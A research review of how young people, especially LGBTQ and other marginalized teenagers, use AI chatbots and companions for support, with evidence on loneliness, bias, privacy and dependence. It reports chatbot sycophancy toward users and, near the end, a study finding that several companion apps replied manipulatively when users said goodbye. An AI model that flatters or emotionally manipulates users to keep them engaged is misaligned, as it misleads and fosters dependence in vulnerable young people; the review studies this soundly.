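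Hostility from other people is a more obvious reason to turn to a chatbot. One boy in Liem's study was trying to understand what it meant for him to be both bisexual and Muslim. He expected a backlash if he asked in his own community, so he looked on Reddit, where people wrote harsh things about being queer and Muslim. He asked ChatGPT only after that.

Some young people turn to chatbots even when they have supportive people around them. Another of Liem's participants lives in a progressive area and says that at least a third of her school is openly queer. She had just started her first relationship with a girl, sensed some tension and asked her friends how to be a better partner. They told her she was doing everything right, but she wanted criticism, so she asked ChatGPT.

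Liem concludes that a mismatch between the support someone needs and the support they get can be as isolating as having none. By the usual definition this girl is not isolated, and a school that identified isolated pupils by counting their friends would miss her. Hopelab heard more everyday versions of the same complaint. When an Asian teenage boy was nervous before a big soccer game, his father only told him to focus, while a chatbot gave him steps for calming down. A Black teenage girl said her parents' advice was too superficial. Such mismatches may help explain why 92% of the OxWell pupils who used AI for support had also had help from somewhere else, since that help may not have been the kind they needed.

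### Confiding at low social risk

Confiding in a chatbot appealed to young people before ChatGPT-style systems existed. Shekarchi and colleagues describe interviews about a possible support chatbot with 20 rural LGBTQ young people, who liked the idea that they would be less anxious talking to something other than a real person. Young people now give the same reason for using actual chatbots. A Black teenage girl told Hopelab that she asked a chatbot questions about her body because she didn't feel judged. A white nonbinary young adult with severe trust issues wanted assurance that nobody would use what they said against them. In Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions*, which covers 1,009 British users aged 13 to 18, teenagers also valued expressing themselves without criticism. Of these users, 52% had confided in AI about something serious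 at least once, but 44% said they would never choose it over a person for a serious matter.

People who are not out risk more than embarrassment when they confide in someone, and a chatbot lets them ask questions before deciding whether to tell anyone. One adult surveyed by Hobbs and colleagues had asked AI how transitioning might change their sexual orientation, and explained that they were still in the closet at the time. Asking a friend would have meant coming out to that friend.

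LGBTQ young people can also use chatbots to rehearse coming out. Ten of the 17 LGBTQ participants for whom Ma and colleagues report this figure had practiced social situations with a chatbot, while none of the straight participants had. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since the researchers asked only LGBTQ participants how chatbots related to their identity. One lesbian participant had a chatbot play her brother so that she could practice coming out to him. The chatbot reacted kindly, and so did her brother when she told him, but she put this down to luck and thought it risky to expect a real brother to behave like the simulated one. If a chatbot plays every relative as accepting, the practice would be least useful to those with the most hostile families.

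Participants use the word "privacy" to mean both privacy from people they know and privacy from companies and governments. A chatbot provides the first fairly well, as long as nobody else opens the phone or laptop. One gay man in the study by Ma and colleagues felt safer with a chatbot after his mother had gone through his belongings. Views on the second kind differ. A young adult told Hopelab that you can just delete a ChatGPT log, which overlooks any copies the company keeps. A transgender man in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues felt positive about AI in general but would not mention his identity to it, in case the government was trying to track transgender people. He called this "conspiracy stuff" but still tried not to leave a record. The young people with the most to fear from exposure therefore have the strongest reasons to use a chatbot and also to avoid one.

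Many young people also keep their chatbot use secret. Figueroa and colleagues found that most of the 48 participants hid their social and emotional use of AI from parents, peers and teachers. In RAND's November survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, most of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. This secrecy prevents other people from correcting a bad answer.

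### Gentle replies and honest ones

ChatGPT gave the bisexual Muslim boy much the same answers as Reddit, but more gently, which let him consider what he read instead of resisting it. Liem takes this as a sign that teenagers sometimes want gentler guidance rather than a different answer. He contrasts this with the usual concern about whether chatbots are accurate.

What ChatGPT told the boy matters as well as its tone. By Liem's account, what he had read on Reddit was hostile. If ChatGPT repeated the same message more kindly, the tone may have helped him accept as settled a religious judgment that some queer Muslims dispute. Or ChatGPT may have given him a fair account of how his community would probably react, which he needed to know. Liem's retelling is too short to tell which happened, and only the second is clearly a benefit.

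Some young people value replies that seem to come from someone who has been through the same thing. A young Black woman told Hopelab that she talked to ChatGPT about the microaggressions she experienced because her white best friend could not understand them. Another participant said that ChatGPT's replies sounded as if it had been through the same situation, whereas a therapist would only empathize. A young Latino man preferred chatbots to therapy for a similar reason. Hopelab worries that this simulated experience could replace meeting people who really share it, though the young woman's alternative at that moment was a friend who did not understand.

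Participants also want an honest outside opinion, which conflicts with gentleness. A multiracial young woman asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong in a conflict, because the people around her tended to take her side. But ChatGPT had only her version of events, and chatbots tend toward sycophancy, agreeing with users and flattering them. Other participants had noticed this. A Black teenage girl asked why anyone who has something that always agrees would talk to a person who might not. In an account of the 48-person study written for Hopelab, Figueroa quotes a Hispanic nonbinary young adult who found that after very minor conflicts, a chatbot would jump to saying that the other person was mistreating them.

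These accounts cast some doubt on the case of the girl whose friends only reassured her. Liem describes why she turned to ChatGPT but not what it told her. It may have answered frankly, particularly if she asked for criticism, or it may have reassured her as her friends did, but at greater length.

### Bias in the data and bias in the people

The same girl said she wanted her friends' point of view and then an unbiased one, although she knew that AI is biased. Liem explains this by separating two kinds of bias. Epistemic bias comes from training data that represent some people poorly, such as text that treats everyone as straight. Relational bias comes from the loyalties and prejudices of the people around a teenager, and includes both the backlash the Muslim boy feared and friends' unwillingness to criticize. A teenager may accept some epistemic bias to escape relational bias.

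Liem's participants found epistemic bias the easier of the two to deal with. They could word a question more pointedly or stop using the tool, but could not easily change what a friend or a congregation thought. These responses work only if the user notices the bias. When Groos used ChatGPT to prepare for job interviews, it described her strengths in softer, more feminine terms than she would choose. She noticed because she studies responsible AI, and she doubts that a confused 14-year-old in her hometown would notice.

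The survey by Hobbs and colleagues supports her concern. Several participants described AI as unbiased, neutral or objective, and the researchers cite only two who avoided it because of social bias in the model. A lesbian who lived in a rural, religious area and was considering whether she was nonbinary expected better information from a chatbot than from the people she met every day. She may well be right. But while a hostile neighbor's prejudice is easy to recognize, she had no comparable way to judge the slant of a chatbot, whose answers have no visible author. Hobbs and colleagues draw on the feminist scholar Donna Haraway, who argued that all knowledge comes from someone in a particular position, and that a source that hides its position looks objective.

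### Taking the answer back to people

A third participant in Liem's work used ChatGPT to think about where they might fit on the aromantic and asexual spectrum, which covers people who feel little or no romantic or sexual attraction. Online quizzes had just given them a label, which felt restrictive. ChatGPT discussed the topic with them and suggested questions they would not have thought to ask. They then talked to their partner about how different labels might fit, and over time tried the labels out when introducing themselves among friends.

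Liem considers this last step essential because he thinks exploring an identity eventually requires someone who knows you and can see you change. The teenager's partner and friends knew their history, whereas a chatbot has only what the user has typed. Better memory would reduce this difference but not remove it, because a friend also notices things that nobody has thought to mention.

He also thinks AI tends to converge on an answer, and that teenagers who are still working out who they are may feel pressed to settle the question. In the case he described, ChatGPT left more room than a quiz that assigns a label. But it probably offered less variety than Tumblr did when Liem was young, where he saw a hundred ways of being queer and nobody asked him to pick one.

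Chatbots also offer no community. Most of the young people Liem works with name social media as one of their most important resources, and his trans participants say it shows them that others feel as they do. One participant would miss "the personality of the internet", such as the colors and the pictures of queer people on an LGBTQ organization's website, which Liem calls ambient affirmation. In the earlier study of adults by Ma and colleagues, one man asked on Reddit whether anyone had been through the same thing when a chatbot's answer did not suit him. He said the chatbot always told him he was great, but people on Reddit might suggest suing his manager. Community also has drawbacks, as the Muslim boy found on Reddit.

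Other users get help communicating with people. Hopelab's participants asked how to begin a difficult conversation at work or word an email to a grieving friend. Among Bangor's teenage users, 26% believed that AI companions were helping them make more human friends, 7% believed that AI was replacing some of their friendships, and 67% saw no effect. These figures are based on users' own impressions, and it would be hard for users to count friendships they might have formed without AI.

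Some young people see drawbacks in confiding in a chatbot instead of a person. A young Black woman told Figueroa that she might be more comfortable speaking up about her feelings if she couldn't "hide behind a robot". A poster on r/teenagers who repeatedly sought support from ChatGPT and Gemini felt praised and appreciated, but concluded that it was like talking to a mirror. A nonbinary young adult in Hopelab's study thought chatbots were more thorough than people, but said that sometimes what matters is being close to somebody for half an hour.

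### Why some refuse

Teenagers who refuse AI on principle also give personal reasons. One of Liem's participants hopes to become an artist and avoids AI because they see it as the opposite of human creation. They value imperfection and mess, and think AI exists to refine and optimize. Improving a companion's design would not address this objection and might strengthen it.

Whether young people refuse to use a chatbot can also depend on what they would use it for. Hobbs and colleagues asked participants about 15 situations in which someone might consult a chatbot. Only 12% of LGBTQ participants had used or would use one for tips before a new sexual experience, compared with an average of 39% for the other relationship questions. One participant said that even the idea felt gross and that they would leave a partner who consulted AI about their relationship. Another did not want to discuss a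 partner with AI because the partner had not consented. Some worried that relying on AI to answer their questions would weaken their own thinking. Figueroa quotes a Black teenage girl who did not want to become attached to something whose servers might shut down.

Many people who prefer human support already have it. A bisexual participant in the same survey saw no reason to ask AI about mental health when friends and family could help more. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that people with strong social ties have more reason to doubt a chatbot's support and less reason to trust its maker with their data. Strong ties can't fully explain refusal among LGBTQ young people, who were more likely than others in the Rithm survey both to abstain and to feel they had no one to turn to.

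Transgender participants were the most skeptical. A third of them felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 72.5% of other LGBTQ participants. On average, LGBTQ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot in any given situation, with a plausible range from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. Only 13 participants were not LGBTQ, and the researchers discarded 21 of the 100 completed questionnaires because they looked automated or careless. Still, lower use among LGBTQ participants would fit the American evidence that many LGBTQ people avoid AI.

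### Who is missing from the interviews

There appear to be no published interviews with autistic teenagers about AI companions, and the closest evidence concerns adults. Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026) interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults, including people with autism, ADHD and social anxiety, for *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) draws on 3,984 social media posts by autistic users, who described using ChatGPT to manage their emotions and interpret what non-autistic people mean.

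People can be comfortable with a chatbot's advice even when the advice is bad. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants preferred a chatbot to a person working with the researchers for advice about communication at work. They liked its structured answers and earnest tone. Qualified practitioners warned that its advice could be misleading or harmful and often seemed to assume a non-autistic point of view. In other research, some autistic users felt they had to disclose their autism to get relevant advice. Teenagers who have no diagnosis yet, or do not want to share one with a chatbot, do not have that option.

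Researchers could include autistic teenagers in their studies. In *Autiverse*, ten autistic teenagers produced 122 journal entries over two weeks with the help of an AI system. They usually described concrete events first and their emotions later, when the chatbot asked. The tool was a research prototype for journaling, not a companion, but similar questions about emotions might help interviewers learn what autistic teenagers get from Character.AI.

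Physically disabled young people are also missing from the research. Eighteen of the adults Hobbs and colleagues surveyed were disabled, but the researchers did not compare them with the rest. Nobody appears to have asked deaf teenagers or wheelchair users whether a chatbot makes up for places they cannot go or conversations they cannot easily join.

The interviews include ethnic-minority young people, mainly in mixed American samples. Hopelab gives the race and gender of the people it quotes but does not compare groups. On a Health Affairs podcast, Figueroa mentioned a teenager from a culture that stigmatizes seeking help for mental health. Such stigma could be one reason Asian pupils in England use chatbots for support more than White pupils do, and familiarity with AI could be another. Interviews with those pupils could help separate the two explanations, but no such interviews seem to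 exist.

*First-hand experiences of belonging among child refugees and asylum seekers, post-migration*, a synthesis of earlier research, describes intense loneliness among these children. One young refugee drew himself as a boat alone at sea, unsure where he was heading. Friends their own age protected some of the children and translated for them. A chatbot could also translate, and could converse in a child's first language, but there is no interview evidence on whether young refugees use one that way or what they would miss if they did.

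## Whether the support reduces loneliness and distress

Talking to a chatbot can lift someone's mood for a while, but it is doubtful that these conversations make people less lonely over weeks. In two trials that gave the comparison group something else to do, a companion did no better than word games or a one-sentence journal. Almost nobody has tested companions on marginalized young people.

In OxWell, 56% of the English users called a chatbot "helpful", but they could have meant, for example, that they felt calmer after a conversation, less lonely by the end of term, or closer to their friends. Each of these claims needs a different kind of study. To show that a conversation brings relief, researchers can measure people's mood before and after it and compare the change with that of people who spent the same time on something else. To show that regular use reduces loneliness, they have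 to follow users and a comparison group for weeks and measure loneliness at times when participants haven't just used the chatbot. Claims about relationships with other people also require a measure of friendships or time spent together, preferably over months, since friendships form slowly.

Researchers should always decide at random who gets the chatbot. They should also give the comparison group something to do, because people in a study of loneliness may feel better just from thinking about their day.

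### Relief after a conversation

The evidence for short-term relief is fairly good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarizes experiments that De Freitas and his colleagues published in 2024. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Those who used the companion every day for a week kept getting relief, but the relief did not grow from day to day.

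Temporary relief may still matter a great deal to someone who is alone at night. De Freitas also cites a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika. In answers to open questions, 30 of them (3%) volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, and others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. But suicidal thoughts often come and go, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of the 30 would have got through the crisis without Replika.

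### Loneliness over weeks

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the most useful trial for judging effects on young people. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at the university to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

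Over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among those who talked to a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but their loneliness fell no further. Without the journal group, the 2% fall might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot.

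Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students showed less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else. Another, more practical reason may be that a classmate can invite you to a study group. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details at the end.

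The comparison may have put the chatbot at a slight disadvantage. The human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and De Freitas notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model far less capable than today's chatbots. The students were not very lonely at the start and had plenty of potential friends nearby. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions could do more for isolated people. A closeted teenager in a small town, for example, may have no friendly classmate to text. But the journal is the more relevant comparison for that teenager, and Sam did no better than the journal either.

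In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 78 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only a difference of roughly half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

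Other student trials have had better results. De Freitas describes a six-week study he co-wrote, in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students given nothing. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a positive result from another trial, but its participants probably knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

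| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, described by UBC | 296 first-semester university students | Texting a peer, or a one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | Fell about 9% with a peer, 2% with the chatbot or journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, median age 32 | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
| Cachia and colleagues, described by De Freitas | College students | No app | 6 weeks | Lower with the companion |

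These results don't necessarily conflict. A companion may well be better than nothing, but so may a journal or any other daily routine. The wellness app could also be a better product than Sam or Replika. To find out, someone would have to test the app against another activity that takes as much time.

None of these trials recruited school pupils. Guingrich and Graziano's participants were adults, mostly over 30, and the other trials recruited students at the upper end of the age range that concerns policymakers.

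### Life with other people

Guingrich and Graziano also gave participants a questionnaire on social health, which covers relationships and the sense of belonging, and again found no significant difference between the groups. The more humanlike participants considered Replika, the more they believed it had improved their dealings with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day (1 would be a perfect match). But seeing Replika as humanlike had no significant link with their social health scores. Someone who feels that Replika is almost a person may also feel that it is doing them good, whether or not their relationships have improved. The 26% of British teenage users who told Bangor University that companions were helping them make friends may be right, but this result is a reason not to rely on their reports alone.

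A week into the trial, Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Talking to Replika may have made people more eager to see others, or left them wanting something it could not give.

Chatbots might also improve relationships by letting people rehearse conversations. Shekarchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which 307 people used AI characters to practice coming out and standing up for LGBTQ people. One version of the exercise increased participants' self-rated confidence and empathy immediately afterward. However, the sample was not limited to young people, and whether participants' real conversations went any better is unknown.

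### Why companion users are lonelier

In the survey by Maples and colleagues, 90% of the students who used Replika were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. This gap could exist solely because lonely students are more likely to start using Replika.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely ones and 10% of the others use an AI companion. Then 60 of the 140 users are lonely (43%), compared with 140 of the 860 non-users (16%), even though the companion has changed nobody's feelings. This kind of selection can even make a benefit look like harm. If the companion ended the loneliness of 10 of those 60 users, 36% of users would still be lonely, more than twice the rate among non-users.

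In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, and their wellbeing was about half a standard deviation lower than that of other users. The gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it more. Across the whole sample, however, more intensive users had higher wellbeing.

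People with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, as one would expect if lonely people choose AI companions. The wellbeing score also included loneliness and social support, so someone with few friends would probably have scored low before using the app. Non-binary users were about 18 percentage points more likely than others to name companionship as their main purpose. That difference did not appear in how they described their relationship with the chatbot or in the conversations that some users donated.

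In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get around selection by following people over time. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. The researchers matched similar users across groups and compared changes instead of levels. In an invented example, if the share of posts mentioning loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 3% to 4% among their matches, the estimated effect would be two percentage points, the difference between the two increases.

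By this method, Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after joining the forums. They also wrote more about grief and other people.

Comparing changes over time accounts for users who were always lonelier than their matches, but not for whatever made them turn to Replika when they did. Someone whose marriage has just ended may download a companion and start writing sadder posts in the same month. The company behind Replika also removed erotic role-play in February 2023, near the start of the period from which Yuan and colleagues drew their users. De Freitas reports that users' posts became sadder after that update, so some of the distress may have come from losing the companion they knew. The users' ages are unknown, so the result may not apply to teenagers.

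The best evidence that chatbot use and loneliness may increase each other comes from a year-long panel study. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times. People who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He would not call the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

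In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, heavier chatbot users were lonelier and socialized less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not how much people used it, so this result may reflect selection, with lonelier people choosing to use it more. Every participant got a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

### The evidence on marginalized young people

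Two small studies measured how marginalized young people were doing before and after they used a chatbot, though neither chatbot was a companion in the usual sense. REALbot teaches LGBTQ young people in the rural United States to use social media in ways that might reduce their isolation. It follows a fixed script on Facebook Messenger and Instagram, with infographics, videos and stories whose endings depend on the user's choices. In *A chatbot-delivered intervention for optimizing social media use and reducing perceived isolation*, Escobar-Viera, Porta and colleagues (2023) gave it to 20 people aged 14 to 19 for a week. They did not require parents' consent, so that taking part would not out anyone.

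The researchers mainly wanted to know whether young people would use REALbot. Participants liked it and sent it 49 messages on average, but their isolation and depressive symptoms did not change significantly. A one-week study of 20 people could have detected only a fairly large change.

Alongside is a wellness app that schools offer to their pupils, with a chatbot, videos, a journal and a tool for setting goals. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it at five schools in Texas and New Mexico. Some of the team work for the company that makes the app. Most pupils at these schools came from ethnic minorities and qualified for free or cheaper lunches, so this is rare evidence from poorer communities. The chatbot combined scripted exercises with sympathetic remarks written by generative AI.

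Average distress fell from 14.3 to 12.4 on a 40-point scale after one month, but it was not significantly lower after three. Loneliness did not change significantly at either point. At one month, 11 of the 60 users who said whether they were LGBTQ said they were, and they improved more than others only among pupils who had started with high distress. By the third month, LGBTQ pupils had improved more than others, though there were only 15 of them.

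The study is weak evidence that the app reduced distress, partly because it had no control group. Only 43 of the 3,419 eligible pupils supplied the distress scores used for the one-month result, and only 85 supplied those used for the three-month result. At one school, so many pupils reported thoughts of self-harm that the counselors were overwhelmed, and staff became reluctant to press for follow-up surveys. Users chatted for an average of 18 minutes over the three months, and those who used the app more did not reliably improve more.

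Pupils who began using Alongside with distress scores above 14 fell from an average of 21.0 to 17.7 over three months. Alongside seemed to work best for these pupils, but people selected because they are doing badly tend to improve without any help, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 pupils all have a usual distress score of 12, but on any given day half have a bad day and score 18 while the rest have a good day and score 6. A researcher who picks everyone above 14 gets the 50 pupils having a bad day. A month later, half of those 50 are having a good day, so their average has dropped from 18 to 12 without any treatment.

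Regression to the mean is smaller among real pupils because they differ in their usual distress, but it is still easy to find. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, followed 967 people in New Zealand for six months without treating them. Those who scored highest on a drinking questionnaire at the start tended to see their scores fall the most.

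Something similar probably happened with Alongside. The published averages imply that the 43 pupils who started below the cutoff got worse over three months, with scores rising from about 8.5 to about 10.5, while the distressed pupils got better. End-of-year exams may have raised scores overall, but they do not explain why the two groups' scores converged. The one-month figures look slightly more favorable to the app, since the less distressed pupils barely changed (from about 8.9 to 8.5) while the others improved. Only a control group could show whether the app was responsible. Regression to the mean should also have made REALbot's results look better, because participants had to score at least 16 out of 20 for isolation to take part.

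Shekarchi and colleagues conclude that these technologies have potential for LGBTQ young people but that the evidence does not yet support strong claims. Of the 12 studies with direct evidence, five concern virtual reality rather than chatbots. Among the other seven, only the REALbot study measured isolation or depression before and after use, and it met two of the review's five quality criteria. They found no study comparing AI support for this group with a program run by people, such as Q Chat Space, where adults lead online chats for LGBTQ teenagers. There appear to be no trials of companions for young people who are disabled, neurodivergent or in care.

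*A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* (Williams, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) shows that a randomized trial with this group is possible, although it tested a toy. The trial recruited 153 people with thoughts of self-harm, whose average age was about 20, and only 12 dropped out. Everyone made a safety plan, and a random half also received Purrble, a plush robot with a racing heartbeat that calms as the user strokes it. After 13 weeks, the Purrble group had less trouble managing their emotions and less depression and anxiety than the other group, but self-harm did not differ significantly.

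The Purrble robot does not talk, so its success is not evidence for chatbots. The control group is more relevant because its results resemble those of Alongside's users. Without the robot, 14% of the control group became reliably better at managing their emotions and 13% became reliably worse. Among Alongside's users, 12% were clearly better and 11% clearly worse on a distress scale after three months.

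## How reliance can become dependence

A teenager can use a chatbot often without depending on it emotionally. If she talks to ChatGPT every evening, she relies on it, but she isn't emotionally dependent if she still sleeps, studies and sees friends as before and could stop without much difficulty.

Researchers usually describe the change from reliance to dependence as a sequence of steps. A distressed young person opens a chat and gets a warm, agreeable reply. The relief makes them more likely to return. Over time, the chatbot's memory and consistent personality make the exchanges feel like a relationship, the young person spends less time with other people, and stopping becomes painful. Experiments support the claims that warm replies appeal to users, that chatting brings brief relief, and that a well-timed plea from the chatbot can keep users from leaving. The evidence that stopping hurts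 comes mainly from adults, and the claim that companions reduce time with other people is still largely an inference. No study seems to have followed a group of teenagers through the whole sequence.

### Why warm replies appeal

The OxWell survey and the year-long panel of adults both suggest that distress leads people to chatbots. The style of the replies may affect how attached they become. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied what they call a relational style, in which a chatbot writes as a friend would, expressing feelings and commitment to the user. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15 through an online research panel. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a pupil whose project group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot expressed care and pride and promised support "no matter what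 happens". In the other, its replies were kind but mentioned that AI does not have feelings and described what many students experience.

Of the 253 adolescents who gave a preference, 66.8% chose the friend-like chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Another 27 did not want to talk to either, and four were unsure. Including these 31 adolescents lowers the share who chose the friend-like chatbot to about 60%. Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% of those who gave a preference also chose the friend-like version for their child.

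Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships, as rated by their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. Their average scores were 46.6 and 51.9, on a scale with a norm of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Those who preferred the friend-like chatbot also reported more stress (55.8 compared with 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9). Their parent-rated friendship scores were about four points lower than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly, and the differences in isolation were small and inconclusive.

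Kim and colleagues conclude that a friend-like style especially attracts vulnerable adolescents. But two-thirds of the adolescents with a preference chose that style, and on average they scored close to the mean for the whole sample, which was 49.5 for anxiety. Much of the contrast comes from the roughly 35 adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot and were unusually calm. The result could also mean that most adolescents like a friendly chatbot, while a small, contented group does not.

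On a five-point scale, the friend-like chatbot scored 0.41 points higher for helpfulness. Because this difference was not statistically significant, the researchers also suggest that designers could make chatbots more transparent without making them seem less helpful. That is doubtful, since the gap was larger than the 0.31-point gap for trust, which was significant. The adolescents only read conversations rather than having their own, and the study did not measure dependence.

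The next step, in which relief leads people to return to the companion, is plausible but mostly untested. Experiments have shown that people feel less lonely after talking to a companion, and people generally repeat what makes them feel better. But the week-long experiment that De Freitas describes could not show whether relief brought participants back, because the researchers asked them to chat every day. A better test would vary how comforting the replies were and let participants decide whether to return.

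### How a chatbot comes to feel like someone

De Freitas argues that users form attachments to companions much as they do to people, seeking closeness and comfort and suffering when separated. In one study he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The difference may come from Replika's design, but people who already wanted a relationship with a chatbot may also be more likely to choose Replika and keep using it.

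Namvarpour and colleagues give three reasons why AI companions seem like a person. Companions respond to what the user has just written, their memory gives the user a sense of shared history, and their stable personality makes them recognizable. A character in a novel has a personality but cannot reply, and early chatbots remembered very little. The researchers developed this explanation from the 3,930 Reddit posts they collected. They have not tested whether, for instance, a companion without memory would cause less attachment.

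Many of the posts describe comfort, but others describe guilt, grief and panic. One poster knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. A third felt that a character had died when an update changed its personality.

Knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent these feelings. This is a problem for the transparent style, because users already know that a chatbot has no feelings. Reminding them could still help if it makes replies less intimate. In the experiment with adolescents, the transparent chatbot scored 2.83 out of 5 for emotional closeness, compared with 3.62 for the friend-like one.

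Some of the harm in the posts would be hard for a parent or teacher to notice. One poster did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Another kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Some could not always tell whether a memory came from life or from a chat.

### Why Reddit posts overstate the problem

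These posts show that these experiences happen, but not how often. People who have a problem with a chatbot have more reason to post about it than people who don't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenage users are dependent, and that 20% of the dependent users but only 2% of the others post once about their chatbot. Dependent users would write 20 posts and the other 900 users would write 18, so more than half of the posts would describe dependence, though only a tenth of users are dependent.

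The way Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts adds to this bias. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 forums for relevant ones by keyword, giving extra weight to combinations such as attachment with distress. They then had a language model extract quotations, prioritizing dependence, difficulty stopping and similar problems. That was reasonable for a study of overreliance, but the proportion of posts in each theme is therefore weak evidence about teenagers in general.

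The study also used a language model to identify authors who were probably between 13 and 17, partly from mentions of school, teachers and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers. Teenagers who wrote about neglecting their homework were probably easier to identify than those who wrote only about a character, so the study may overrepresent trouble at school.

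### Whether companions take time from people

One Reddit poster used a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another practiced romantic conversations with a chatbot and gained the confidence to tell a crush how he felt. Companions may therefore reduce contact with people for some teenagers and increase it for others, and an average across all of them could hide both effects.

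Experiments have not settled whether chatbots replace human contact. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial found no significant effect on social health, but friendships could take longer to change. De Freitas thinks the strongest evidence that chatbots replace human contact comes from the MIT and OpenAI trial and the year-long panel, but neither study included a comparison without AI.

He also suggests that users may become dependent because they feel responsible for their companions, which often express needs of their own. Users may then give them care that would otherwise go to friends. If he is right, guilt about leaving a companion should predict less contact with people, even among users who get equal comfort from it. Researchers have not yet tested this, but it would explain why the poster who liked someone at school felt disloyal.

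### Why stopping is hard

The best evidence that losing a companion hurts users comes from changes that companies imposed on them. De Freitas describes research on Replika's removal of erotic role-play and on OpenAI's replacement of an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5 in 2025. Users' Reddit posts became more negative after both changes, but the signs of loss were stronger among Replika users. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. They expected to mourn only a pet more.

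An update reaches all users at once, so its timing does not depend on whether a particular user has just had a breakup or a bad week. That makes these results more convincing than a comparison of users with non-users. But the results mainly concern adults, and many users lost only a particular feature or personality and kept the app, which is a smaller loss than that of the teenagers whom Character.AI cut off from open-ended chat.

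A relationship with a companion also has no natural end. Friends move away or drift apart, but a companion is available for as long as the company runs it. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this could leave users feeling obliged to continue. They describe a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. One possible remedy they mention is to build in endings like those in Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones found a partner and left home.

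Some companions discourage users from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used a language model to play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative. Five of the apps produced manipulative replies: PolyBuzz (59% of conversations), Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth, Flourish, is designed for wellness and produced none.

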